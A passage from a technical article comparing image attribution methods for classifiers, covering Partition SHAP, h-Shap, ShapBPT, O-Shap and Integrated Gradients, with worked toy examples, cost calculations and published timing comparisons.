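A balanced tree of depth d has M = 2^d leaves, so 4^d equals M² and the cost grows with the square of the number of regions. That is far less than the 2^M evaluations for exact Shapley values. For 64 regions, exact Owen values take 2,732 evaluations, not many more than the 2,176 with which the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP would by default estimate Shapley values. But the square of the number of pixels is still enormous:

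| Smallest rectangle in a 224 × 224 image | Number of rectangles | Evaluations for exact Owen values |
|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 4 | 12 |
| 56 × 56 | 16 | 172 |
| 28 × 28 | 64 | 2,732 |
| 14 × 14 | 256 | 43,692 |
| 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 699,052 |
| Single pixel | 50,176 | about 1.9 billion |

At 1,000 images per second, the last row would take about 22 days for one explanation. The explainer therefore works within a budget.

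### Spending a limited budget

The default budget in SHAP's *_partition.py* is 500 evaluations. Two are used for the baseline and the original image, which leaves enough for 249 splits. Dividing the image evenly would stop at 16 squares, because dividing it into 32 rectangles would take 684 evaluations. The explainer therefore concentrates on the rectangles that seem to matter.

The explainer keeps a queue in which each entry is one rectangle in one context. An entry's priority is the absolute change in score when the rectangle appears in that context, multiplied by a weight that halves with every cut. The explainer splits the entry with the highest priority and adds four new entries, one for each half in each of two contexts. A rectangle that lowers the score is as likely to be split as one that raises it by the same amount, and the same rectangle may be split in one context and stay whole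 in another. If the user asks about several classes at once, the largest change for any of them sets the priority, so splits made for one class leave fewer model evaluations for the others.

In the toy case, this rule gives the exact Owen values after 8 evaluations instead of 12. Revealing the eyes changes the score by 1 if the lower half is visible and by 0 if it is hidden, and revealing the lower half has the same effect depending on whether the eyes are visible. The explainer splits the two entries with a change of 1. The remaining entries have a priority of zero, and in this case splitting them would not change the Owen values.

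A rectangle can also have a priority of zero because effects inside it cancel. Suppose a dog and a cat are in the same rectangle, and the dog raises the "dog" score by 0.3 while the cat lowers it by 0.3. Revealing the rectangle leaves the score unchanged, so its entry goes to the back of the queue. If the budget runs out before the explainer reaches that entry, both animals get an attribution of zero in that context. If an early cut had passed between them, the explainer would have found both at once.

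When the budget runs out, the algorithm spreads the credit of each remaining entry evenly over the pixels of its rectangle. A large block of uniform colour in the map can therefore mean that the algorithm never split that block. The result hardly varies between runs, because the explainer draws no random coalitions and uses random numbers only to break ties in the queue. Batch size can change the result, though, because the library chooses all the splits for a batch before it has any of that batch's results, so larger batches make the search less adaptive.

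The budget also limits how small a detail the map can show. Following a single path down to depth d in every context takes 2 · (2^d − 1) evaluations. With a budget of 500, the explainer can reach a rectangle of 14 by 28 pixels this way, but one more cut would bring the total to 512. It can go deeper only by skipping contexts in which little seems to change. SHAP's ResNet-50 example uses 5,000 evaluations to get a finer map, but this tenfold increase allows only four more cuts along such a path.

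The code includes an option, off by default, that needs far fewer evaluations because it considers each half in only one context, with its sibling either always hidden or always visible. The number of evaluations is then about twice the number of regions. Any effect that two halves have only together stays with their parent, and the library later spreads it over the parent's pixels. In the toy case with siblings always visible, this gives (1/4, 1/4, 3/4, −1/4). The total is still correct, but the wall now counts as evidence against a face although it never affects the score.

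### Pruning the tree with h-Shap

Contexts account for much of the computation, since their number doubles with every cut. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduces h-Shap, a method that avoids them. It cuts a square into four quadrants, masks everything outside the square, and computes the quadrants' exact Shapley values from 16 evaluations. It discards every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold, such as zero, and keeps cutting the rest until they reach a minimum size. All pixels in the remaining squares get the same attribution, so the map shows which areas are relevant but not how relevant each one is. It also leaves out evidence against the class.

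If k of the smallest squares are relevant, h-Shap needs at most 16 · k evaluations per level. Going from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 takes five levels, so finding ten relevant squares takes at most 800 evaluations, compared with 699,052 for exact Owen values for squares of that size.

The method assumes that the classifier works like a logical OR, returning 1 if any relevant feature is visible. A blood smear, for instance, counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell. Under this assumption, each of the k relevant features has a Shapley value of 1/k, and h-Shap recovers these values exactly if it continues down to single features. If it stops at blocks of s pixels, Teneggi and colleagues guarantee only that the cosine similarity between its map and the exact one is at least 1/√s, which is 1/7 for blocks of 7 by 7 pixels.

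h-Shap can fail completely on the toy classifier, which works like an AND. Suppose the eyes and the mouth lie in three different quadrants. The first round correctly gives each of them 1/3. In the second round, h-Shap reveals parts of one eye while masking everything outside that quadrant. The score stays at 0, so h-Shap discards all the parts. The same happens with the other eye and the mouth, so h-Shap ends up highlighting nothing. Teneggi and colleagues observed a similar breakdown on blood smears when the smallest squares were 5 by 5 pixels, too small for the network to recognise a cell.

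They tested h-Shap on three yes-or-no tasks: finding crosses among coloured shapes in synthetic images, malaria parasites at one stage of development in blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, and green traffic lights in street scenes. They used a small convolutional network for the crosses and ResNet-18 networks for the other two tasks. In all three, h-Shap matched the known objects better than the other Shapley-based methods did, as measured by F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and ran ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse heat map from a network's late convolutional layers, was faster, but its maps were less accurate.

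These tasks suit the OR assumption because one object is enough to determine each label, but ImageNet classes often depend on several parts together. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* reports a mean overlap with the labelled object of 0.22 for h-Shap and 0.28 for SHAP. Both comparisons measure localisation, which can differ from faithfulness when a network relies on the background.

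Quadrant borders may also cut through an object. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps. Doing the same in Partition SHAP should make it less dependent on its midlines, much as averaging over the three pairings did in the toy case, but each shift would need its own budget.

### Trees that follow colour

ShapBPT keeps Partition SHAP's recursion and replaces the rectangles with regions that follow the colours of the image. ShapBPT's *Source code for shap_bpt.shap_bpt* applies the same priority rule to both kinds of tree. The new tree is a binary partition tree, a structure from image coding that grows from the bottom up. At first, every pixel is its own region. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance until only the whole image remains. The distance is

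(colour range)² · area · √perimeter

where all three quantities describe the region that the merger would create, and the squared colour range is a sum over the colour channels. The first factor favours regions of even colour, and the area keeps the tree roughly balanced. Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and a budget of 100 evaluations. Without the colour term, the best overlap between the map and the labelled object fell by 24%, and without the perimeter by 4%. Building the tree takes no model evaluations and, in an example by ShapBPT, about 0.135 seconds for a 224 by 224 image.

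A cut in this tree takes as much computation as a cut in a tree of rectangles, so the tree can only save computation by needing fewer cuts. Two or three cuts might isolate a white bird against a blue sky, while rectangles need many small pieces to trace its outline. Rashid and colleagues found that rectangles needed a much larger budget to achieve similar scores, and describe the colour tree as an accelerator for computing Shapley values.

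That description fits the artificial model used in this convergence test, whose score is the visible share of the labelled object's pixels. Because the model is linear, every tree leads to the same values and only the speed of convergence differs. A real network is not linear, so each tree has its own Owen values, and colour regions and rectangles will converge to different maps. A better score for the colour tree may then come from a better grouping as well as from faster convergence.

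The colour tree is also built without reference to the classifier, so a zebra's stripes may end up in separate branches, and a brown animal may merge early with brown grass. LIME has the same problem with quickshift, but ShapBPT can split a badly drawn region further if the budget allows. Rashid and colleagues considered masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, but these overlap and do not nest, so they need further processing to form a tree.

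### An edge-based tree and the case against rectangles

O-Shap builds its tree partly from the classifier's scores. It starts with the Canny algorithm, which marks sharp changes in brightness, and takes the areas enclosed by these edges as its smallest segments. It then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with everything else masked, and merges neighbours with similar scores, level by level, until one segment covers the whole image. Unlike ShapBPT's tree, this one requires model evaluations before the attribution begins.

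O-Shap's hierarchy may have more than two branches at each node. According to the paper, 50 features arranged as 2 × 5 × 5 need 2^(2+5+5) = 4,096 evaluations instead of 2^50, and for balanced hierarchies the number of evaluations is between the square and the cube of the number of features. With five balanced levels over 50,176 pixels, the paper's formula gives about 10^13 evaluations. A run that takes only a few seconds must therefore stop dividing the image well before it reaches single pixels, or use an approximation.

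The paper argues for this tree using a consistency condition called the positive T-property, which requires that if the model assigns a segment to a class, it also assigns every larger segment containing it to that class. Rectangles can violate this condition. For example, the model may classify a rectangle containing a dog's face as "dog" but not the next larger rectangle, because that one includes too much clutter. The paper concludes that rectangles are unsuitable for Owen values and offers a proof that its own tree satisfies the condition.

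The objection to rectangles is correct, but it applies to every tree, because the root is always the whole image. If a photograph is classified as "dog" but the cat in one corner is classified as "cat" when shown alone, then any tree with a segment for the cat, including O-Shap's, violates the condition.

The proof for O-Shap's tree assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts. This is not generally true of neural networks, and it is false for the toy classifier, where the eyes and the mouth score 0 separately and 1 together. A classifier might also give each of an owl's eyes, shown alone on grey, a similarly high score for "ping-pong ball". O-Shap could then merge them, but the pair might look like an owl and no longer score as a ball. The proof also requires all merged segments to have nearly equal scores, which cannot hold at every level if merging continues until the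 object and its background are one segment.

Attributions can still depend on the grouping when a tree satisfies the condition. The toy tree with {A, B} and {C, D} satisfies it trivially, because no segment smaller than the whole image has a positive score, but the mouth still gets twice as much credit as each eye. O-Shap's merging rule would not help here, since all four regions score 0 on their own and every merger looks equally good. The Owen formula does not need the condition either, because completeness and the other properties of Owen values hold for any tree.

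The condition matters more for adaptive splitting. If a rectangle contains strong evidence but scores low as a whole, the explainer gives it low priority and may never split it, as with the dog and the cat above. A tree that kept opposing evidence apart would reduce this risk, but it is unclear whether O-Shap's tree does this better than rectangles. On ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's mean overlap with the labelled object was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for SHAP, but SHAP scored higher on a measure based on bounding boxes, 0.61 to 0.47. These SHAP scores are not for the rectangle version, which the paper compares with O-Shap only in sample heat maps.

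## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline image

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The method gives every pixel its own attribution, without grouping pixels as Partition SHAP does or sampling randomly as LIME and Kernel SHAP do. It needs gradients, so it cannot explain a classifier that the user can reach only through an online service.

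### Saturation and the path integral

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the target score with respect to every pixel, so using the gradient at the original image as an attribution map would take very little compute. The weakness of this map is saturation, which means that once a network assigns high confidence to a label, small changes to the image barely affect the score, even changes to the object that the label names.

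Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a single-input network that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns the input zero attribution, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

Integrated Gradients also collects the gradients from before the output levelled off. Let x be the original image, x′ the baseline and f the target score. For α between 0 and 1, the image x′ + α(x − x′) has moved a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the original. With a black baseline, it is a darkened copy of the photograph. The attribution of pixel i is its total change in value times its average gradient along this path:

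IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the entire rise in the output.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ over k = 1, …, m of ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

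Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

### The axioms and the choice of path

Added up over all pixels, the formula gives the total change in score along the path, f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies completeness, and it also satisfies the dummy and linearity axioms of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues add two requirements:

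- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in only one input and have different scores, that input gets a non-zero attribution. This follows from completeness. Plain gradients violate it, as the one-input network shows.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their inner structure. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass modified gradients back through the layers, violate it.

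Other paths from the baseline to the image also give attributions with all these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because, they argue, no other single path always gives equal credit to two inputs that have the same values and play the same role. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved four corrected versions, one of which uses linearity, completeness, dummy and a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity.

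An average over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value averages over the M! paths that switch on one region at a time, and it can differ from Integrated Gradients. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line, the first input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1. If the inputs switch on one at a time, the output rises only when the last one switches on. Each input is last in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

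### The toy case and half-faded images

In the toy image, let a, b, c and d measure how far each region has faded in, from 0 (filler) to 1 (original). The classifiers f = abc and f = abc² both fit the earlier description, but the second gives a lower score when the mouth is only partly faded in. Both return 1 when the eyes and the mouth are fully visible and 0 when any of them is fully hidden. Their outputs are the same for all 16 coalitions, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP cannot distinguish between them.

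Integrated Gradients gives different attributions for f = abc and f = abc². On the straight path, a = b = c = d = α. For f = abc, the gradient with respect to a is bc = α², whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The same holds for b and c, and the gradient with respect to d, the wall, is 0, so the attributions are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). For f = abc², the gradients with respect to a and b are both α³, with integral 1/4, while the gradient with respect to c is 2abc = 2α³, with integral 1/2. The attributions are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0).

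We can draw a random order by letting each region appear at a random time between 0 and 1. If A appears at time α, the chance that B and C are already visible is α². For abc, this is also A's gradient at that point of the path, which is why the attributions equal the Shapley values. For abc², the chance is still α² but A's gradient is α³, so the attributions differ from the Shapley values. Partition SHAP also gave (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0) in the toy case, but its extra credit for the mouth came from the grouping, whereas with Integrated Gradients it comes from the classifier's response to half-faded images.

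It is debatable whether the network's response to faded images should count towards the attribution. Fading creates no artificial borders, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the mixtures of image and baseline used to compute the Shapley value cause artefacts because they are unlike anything in the training data. But a photograph at a tenth of its brightness may be just as unlike the training data, and the network's response to a dim mouth may have little to do with why it recognised the bright one.

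### Counting steps and checking the total

Completeness holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for the sum, which provides a test of whether m is large enough. The completeness gap is

δ = | Σ IGᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x′) ) |

where the sum runs over all pixels. For f = abc, the gap is 7.6% of the score difference with 20 steps, 3.0% with 50 and 0.5% with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, and advise users to check the gap and raise m if it is too large. Their translation model, which was highly non-linear, needed 100 to 1,000.

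Placing the steps better reduces how many are needed. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) observed in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* that most of the change in score happens on a short stretch of the path. In one example, the network Inception V3 gave the correct class a probability of 0.83 at α = 0.25 and 0.89 for the complete image. Their algorithm cuts the path into a few equal intervals and runs one forward pass at each border. It then gives each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of its change in probability. Without the square root, intervals with little change got almost no steps. On ImageNet photographs, even spacing needed 2.7 times as many steps as this method to reach a gap of 0.02, and 3.6 times as many to reach 0.005. With more than eight intervals, the gap grew again because some intervals got too few steps.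 *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) describes another way to choose the sample points in advance and reports a lower error at every sample count tested.

A small gap does not guarantee an accurate map, because errors in different pixels can cancel. For f = a² − b² + c, with all three inputs going from 0 to 1, a single step taken at the original image gives the attributions 2, −2 and 1. They add up to 1, the correct total, so the gap is zero, but the exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1.

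Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured such errors on three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the path divides into segments along which the gradient is constant. Their algorithm finds the borders of these segments and computes the integral exactly, using one gradient per segment. When they instead approximated the integral with just enough steps for the total to be approximately right, the attributions were still off by an average of 25%, 24% and 45% on the three networks.

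The three networks needed about 137, 150 and 269 gradients on average to get within 5% of the exact attributions, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, lowered these numbers to 92, 92 and 223. The exact method needed between 2,600 and 14,000 gradients, so it is more useful for calibrating the step count than for producing everyday attribution maps.

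These errors also make the savings from uneven spacing less certain. Bhat and Raychowdhury measured success by the completeness gap. On a flat stretch of the path, the attributions add up to almost zero even if individual pixels have large positive and negative values, so the gap may be small while the sum approximates that stretch poorly.

Convergence does not establish faithfulness. Using more steps brings the sum closer to the integral for a given path and baseline, but it doesn't test whether that integral reflects what the classifier's output depends on. For example, if the mouth in the toy image is black and the baseline is also black, the mouth is already fully present at the start of the path. The attributions for abc are then (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), with no completeness gap. The mouth receives zero attribution even though the classifier cannot recognise a face without it.

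### Choosing a baseline

The mouth, like the black parts of the killer whale, receives zero attribution because the formula multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. Any single-colour baseline has the same effect on parts of the image in that colour. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero for the class and contains no signal, and they consider a black image suitable. However, the filler tests by Picard and colleagues suggest that an image without signal is hard to find.

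*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives. One sets each pixel to the value furthest from the original, which removes the blind spot, but the baseline then contains a lot of information about the photograph. A blurred copy resembles missing information more closely, but blurring hardly changes pixels that look like their neighbours, so they tend to get little credit. Random noise isn't biased toward any colour, but some pixels will match the image by chance.

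Averaging the maps from many random baselines evens out these chance matches. Expected Gradients does this by drawing a new baseline and a new α for every gradient and averaging the results. Two hundred draws take as many gradients as two hundred steps of Integrated Gradients, but random sampling adds its own error. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes the method as computationally demanding because it takes many passes, and proposes a different way to sample baselines. The user must also choose which distribution the baselines come from.

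### Noise in pixel-level maps

Maps from Integrated Gradients often look speckled, with high and low attributions scattered over neighbouring pixels. One cause is saturation, the problem that the path was supposed to overcome. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path where the class logit had completed 90% of its rise. By completeness, the attributions from the late part sum to only 10% of the total. Individually, they were still larger than those from the early part, which is possible because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The size of a map is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared attributions, and a cosine similarity of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern.

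| Network | α at which the logit has made 90% of its rise | Size of late part relative to early part | Similarity of full map to early part | Similarity of full map to late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, the map from the full path resembled the map from the late part more than the map from the early part, although the network's score hardly changed in the late part. Miglani and colleagues found that keeping only the early part made the maps less sensitive to small changes in the image and improved their results on a test that removes pixels in order of attribution. Truncating the path changes what the method computes, whereas uneven spacing only approximates the original integral with fewer steps.

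Mapping the probability of a class instead of its logit can greatly reduce the noise from the saturated part of the path, because the softmax function shrinks the gradients when the probability is close to 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) similarly concentrates on the part of the path where the logit changes fastest. In one of its examples, the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gives a clear map.

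*IDGI* (2023) traces noise to the individual steps. Part of the change to the image in each step runs at right angles to the gradient. That part does not affect the score, but it adds positive attributions to some pixels and negative ones to others. IDGI removes it, which amounts to weighting pixels by their squared gradients, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). The map is cleaner, but because squares are never negative, all pixels get credit of the same sign within a step, and the map can no longer show that one pixel raised the score while another lowered it in that step.

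Other methods change the path and, as Sarpong and Commey note, keep completeness. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy and sharpens it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, so that the path avoids regions where the score changes erratically. The number of gradients grows in the same way as for the straight line, but a graphics processor cannot compute them in parallel for a single image because each of its steps depends on the gradients from the one before.

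Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, avoid that drawback by fixing the path in advance. They argue that the straight line adds fine texture as fast as large shapes, and that networks react erratically to fine texture. Their method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The path adds the strongest patterns first and lets the later ones overlap with them to an adjustable degree. With full overlap, the path is a straight line. The decomposition runs once per image and adds very little computation. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than other path methods, but stress that the mathematical argument for their path does not establish that its attributions are more faithful.

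Learning a path can also change the baseline, which makes it harder to tell which change caused an improvement. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, trained a generative model to turn noise into images, ran it backwards from a photograph to find a matching baseline, and integrated along the model's path. On a subset of CIFAR-10 images, they also integrated along a straight line between the same two end points. The results were comparable. The straight line did slightly better on one faithfulness score and the learned path on another. In this test, the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the shape of the path.

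### Where Integrated Gradients and LIME agree

Adding up the attributions within each superpixel also reduces speckle, and the result can resemble a LIME map. A linear classifier's gradients are its weights, so for such a classifier LIME and Integrated Gradients assign exactly the same value to each superpixel if LIME uses many samples and no penalty, and Integrated Gradients uses LIME's filler image as its baseline.

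For other classifiers, Garreau and Mardaoui approximated the score by a linear function whose slopes are the average gradients on the path from the filler image to the original. LIME's coefficients for that function are again sums of integrated gradients. To test how well these sums match LIME's coefficients for the real network, they used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet challenge. They compared the superpixels with the highest attributions under each method using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five that share three superpixels have an index of 0.43, while two lists of five chosen at random from 60 superpixels have an index of about 0.05 on average.

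| Network | Images | Jaccard index, top 5 | Jaccard index, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like, 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 | 0.36 |

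The overlap is far above chance in every case, but for the ImageNet networks the two methods share only about half of their top five superpixels. Some of the disagreement may be numerical, since LIME's coefficients vary between runs and Integrated Gradients can have a sizeable error with the 20 gradients used here. The coefficients differed considerably in value even where the rankings overlapped.

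The match fails completely for models without useful gradients. A random forest combines many decision trees, and its output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients therefore gives every pixel zero, while LIME still finds differences between masked images.

A smooth score does not guarantee that Integrated Gradients and LIME agree either. In the earlier example, the score is a weighted sum of a five-region detector and a single-region detector, and LIME and the Shapley value rank the regions differently. If the five-region detector multiplies the visibility of its regions, the score is perfectly smooth and Integrated Gradients gives the same result as the Shapley value, so it still disagrees with LIME about which region matters most. Integrated Gradients and LIME agree reliably only if the score is close to linear between the filler image and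 the original.

LIME used 1,000 model evaluations per image in these tests, and Integrated Gradients used 20 gradients. If a gradient took no longer than an evaluation, Integrated Gradients would be at least 50 times faster, not counting the segmentation that both need. Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which of the two maps is more faithful. They used LIME's filler image as the baseline, so the overlap between the maps may not hold for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

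## Computational cost: from model evaluations to seconds

Garreau and Mardaoui's figures of 20 gradients for Integrated Gradients and 1,000 model evaluations for LIME are in different units, because a gradient takes more computation than an evaluation, and neither figure determines how long a user waits. Comparing methods on cost requires four separate measures:

- The number of model evaluations depends on the method and its budget, so it is the same on every machine.
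- Forward-pass equivalents put gradients on the same scale. Each gradient counts as the number of forward passes that would take the same arithmetic.
- Wall-clock time per image is the time that passes on a particular machine. It includes work outside the classifier, such as segmentation and fitting the regression.
- Peak memory is the most memory the computation occupies at any moment. It limits how many images the hardware can process together.

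### What a gradient costs

Nearly all of a classifier's arithmetic takes place in its convolutional and linear layers. Such a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to produce the output y = Wx. In the backward pass, the gradient of the target score with respect to y, written g, is multiplied by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) to give the gradient with respect to x. Since W and Wᵀ have the same number of entries, going backward through the layer takes as much arithmetic as going forward.

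Training, unlike an attribution map, also needs the gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a third product of the same size. A gradient with respect to the image therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes if the software skips the weight gradients, and about as much as three if it computes and discards them. Both figures include the initial forward pass.

| Method and budget | Forward-pass equivalents |
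|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 100 to 150 |
| Partition SHAP, 500 evaluations | 500 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 600 to 900 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,024 samples | 1,024 |

With 50 steps, Integrated Gradients takes about a seventh to a tenth as much arithmetic as LIME or Kernel SHAP, and a fifth to a third as much as Partition SHAP. Most of this advantage disappears at 300 steps, the upper end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found usually sufficient. Integrated Gradients takes as much arithmetic as 1,024-sample Kernel SHAP somewhere between 341 and 512 steps.

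### Memory, batches and latency

Computing a gradient normally requires keeping each layer's output until the backward pass, whereas a plain forward pass can discard it once the next layers have used it. For one image of 224 by 224 pixels, the convolutional layers of ResNet-50 produce about 11 million numbers, which take up 44 megabytes in 32-bit precision. The largest output takes up only 3.2 megabytes. Processing all 50 steps of Integrated Gradients together therefore requires at least 2.2 gigabytes for stored outputs, while a masking method could process 50 images in a fraction of that memory.

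A user who is short of memory can split the steps into smaller batches, but this usually takes longer. A graphics processor starts the network's operations one at a time, and starting one takes about as long for a single image as for fifty. A single image also leaves much of the processor idle. A network can do well on latency, the time one image takes from start to finish, but badly on throughput, the number of images processed per second in full batches, or the reverse.

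*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) timed nine attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an RTX 4090 graphics card. The networks included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and a vision transformer (ViT). One method, Saliency, computes a single gradient at the original image.

| Network | Saliency, seconds per image | Integrated Gradients, seconds per image | Ratio |
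|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.006 | 0.115 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.009 | 0.081 | 9 |
| ViT | 0.009 | 0.124 | 14 |

VGG16 requires almost four times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50, but it has only 16 layers with weights, compared with 50. Computing a single gradient took about the same time on both, probably because the overhead of starting operations outweighed the arithmetic. Integrated Gradients took 2.5 times as long on VGG16 as on ResNet-50, because it processes many images and the arithmetic therefore mattered more.

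Møller and colleagues almost certainly processed the Integrated Gradients steps in batches. Running 50 steps one at a time would take about 50 times as long as computing one gradient, but the ratio for ResNet-50 is 7.

Guided Integrated Gradients and Partition SHAP cannot make full use of batches because their later steps depend on earlier results. Partition SHAP needs several rounds for its 500 evaluations, so it is likely to take longer per evaluation than Kernel SHAP, which can draw all its coalitions in advance.

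### Published timings

Three other papers report times for at least one of the four methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) averages its times over eight networks, including ResNet-50 and several kinds of transformer. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and runs Kernel SHAP on 50 superpixels from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* reports times for four sizes of ResNet.

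| Study | Method | Network | Seconds per image | Steps or samples | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.046 | Not stated | RTX 4090 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | Mean of eight | 0.48 | Not stated | NVIDIA, model not stated |
| Nishankar and colleagues | LIME | Mean of eight | 1.49 | Not stated | NVIDIA, model not stated |
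| O-Shap | Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 1.25 | Not stated | RTX 4080 |
| O-Shap | SHAP, version not stated | ResNet-50 | 3.65 | Not stated | RTX 4080 |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.81 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | Mean of three | 1.64 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 1,024 | Not stated |
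| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | Mean of three | 0.82 | 1,024 | Not stated |

The times are hard to compare because none of the four papers states the batch size or the number of steps for Integrated Gradients. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients takes from 0.046 to 1.25 seconds, a factor of 27. The faster time was measured on an RTX 4090, which can do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per second as the RTX 4080 used for the slower one. That leaves a factor of about 16 that the difference in GPUs doesn't explain.

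Comparing two methods within each study makes it clearer that hardware is not the main cause of the differences in running time between studies. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the score of the masked image. On ResNet-50, it took 200 times as long as Integrated Gradients in the tests by Møller and colleagues but 4.6 times as long in the O-Shap paper. In the eight-network averages of Nishankar and colleagues, it took 1.4 times as long. A faster graphics card speeds up both methods, so it should not change their ratio this much. The studies must have used very different numbers of masks, steps or images per batch.

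The LIME time is just as hard to interpret. Nishankar and colleagues used Captum, whose default is 25 samples. At that default, the 1.49 seconds would be 60 milliseconds per sample, about twice the 32 milliseconds they measured for a whole gradient, so LIME must have spent much of its time outside the network. With 1,000 samples, it would be 1.5 milliseconds per sample, which is plausible for large batches. LIME took three times as long as Integrated Gradients, but we can't tell whether that agrees with the calculated factor of seven to ten without knowing both methods' budgets.

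Another of their results suggests that the shortest times are not very reliable. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, yet it took 21 milliseconds, compared with 32 for Saliency, which computes a single gradient. One possible cause is start-up work included only in the first measurements. Another is that the timer stopped before the graphics processor had finished, since a program hands work to the processor and continues without waiting.

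### Why Integrated Gradients was slower than Kernel SHAP

Prabhakaran and colleagues found Integrated Gradients slower than 1,024-sample Kernel SHAP on every network. It took 0.81 seconds against 0.42 on ResNet-50, 3.05 against 1.35 on ViT-B/16, and 1.08 against 0.70 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. With 50 steps, Integrated Gradients should have been about seven to ten times faster than Kernel SHAP.

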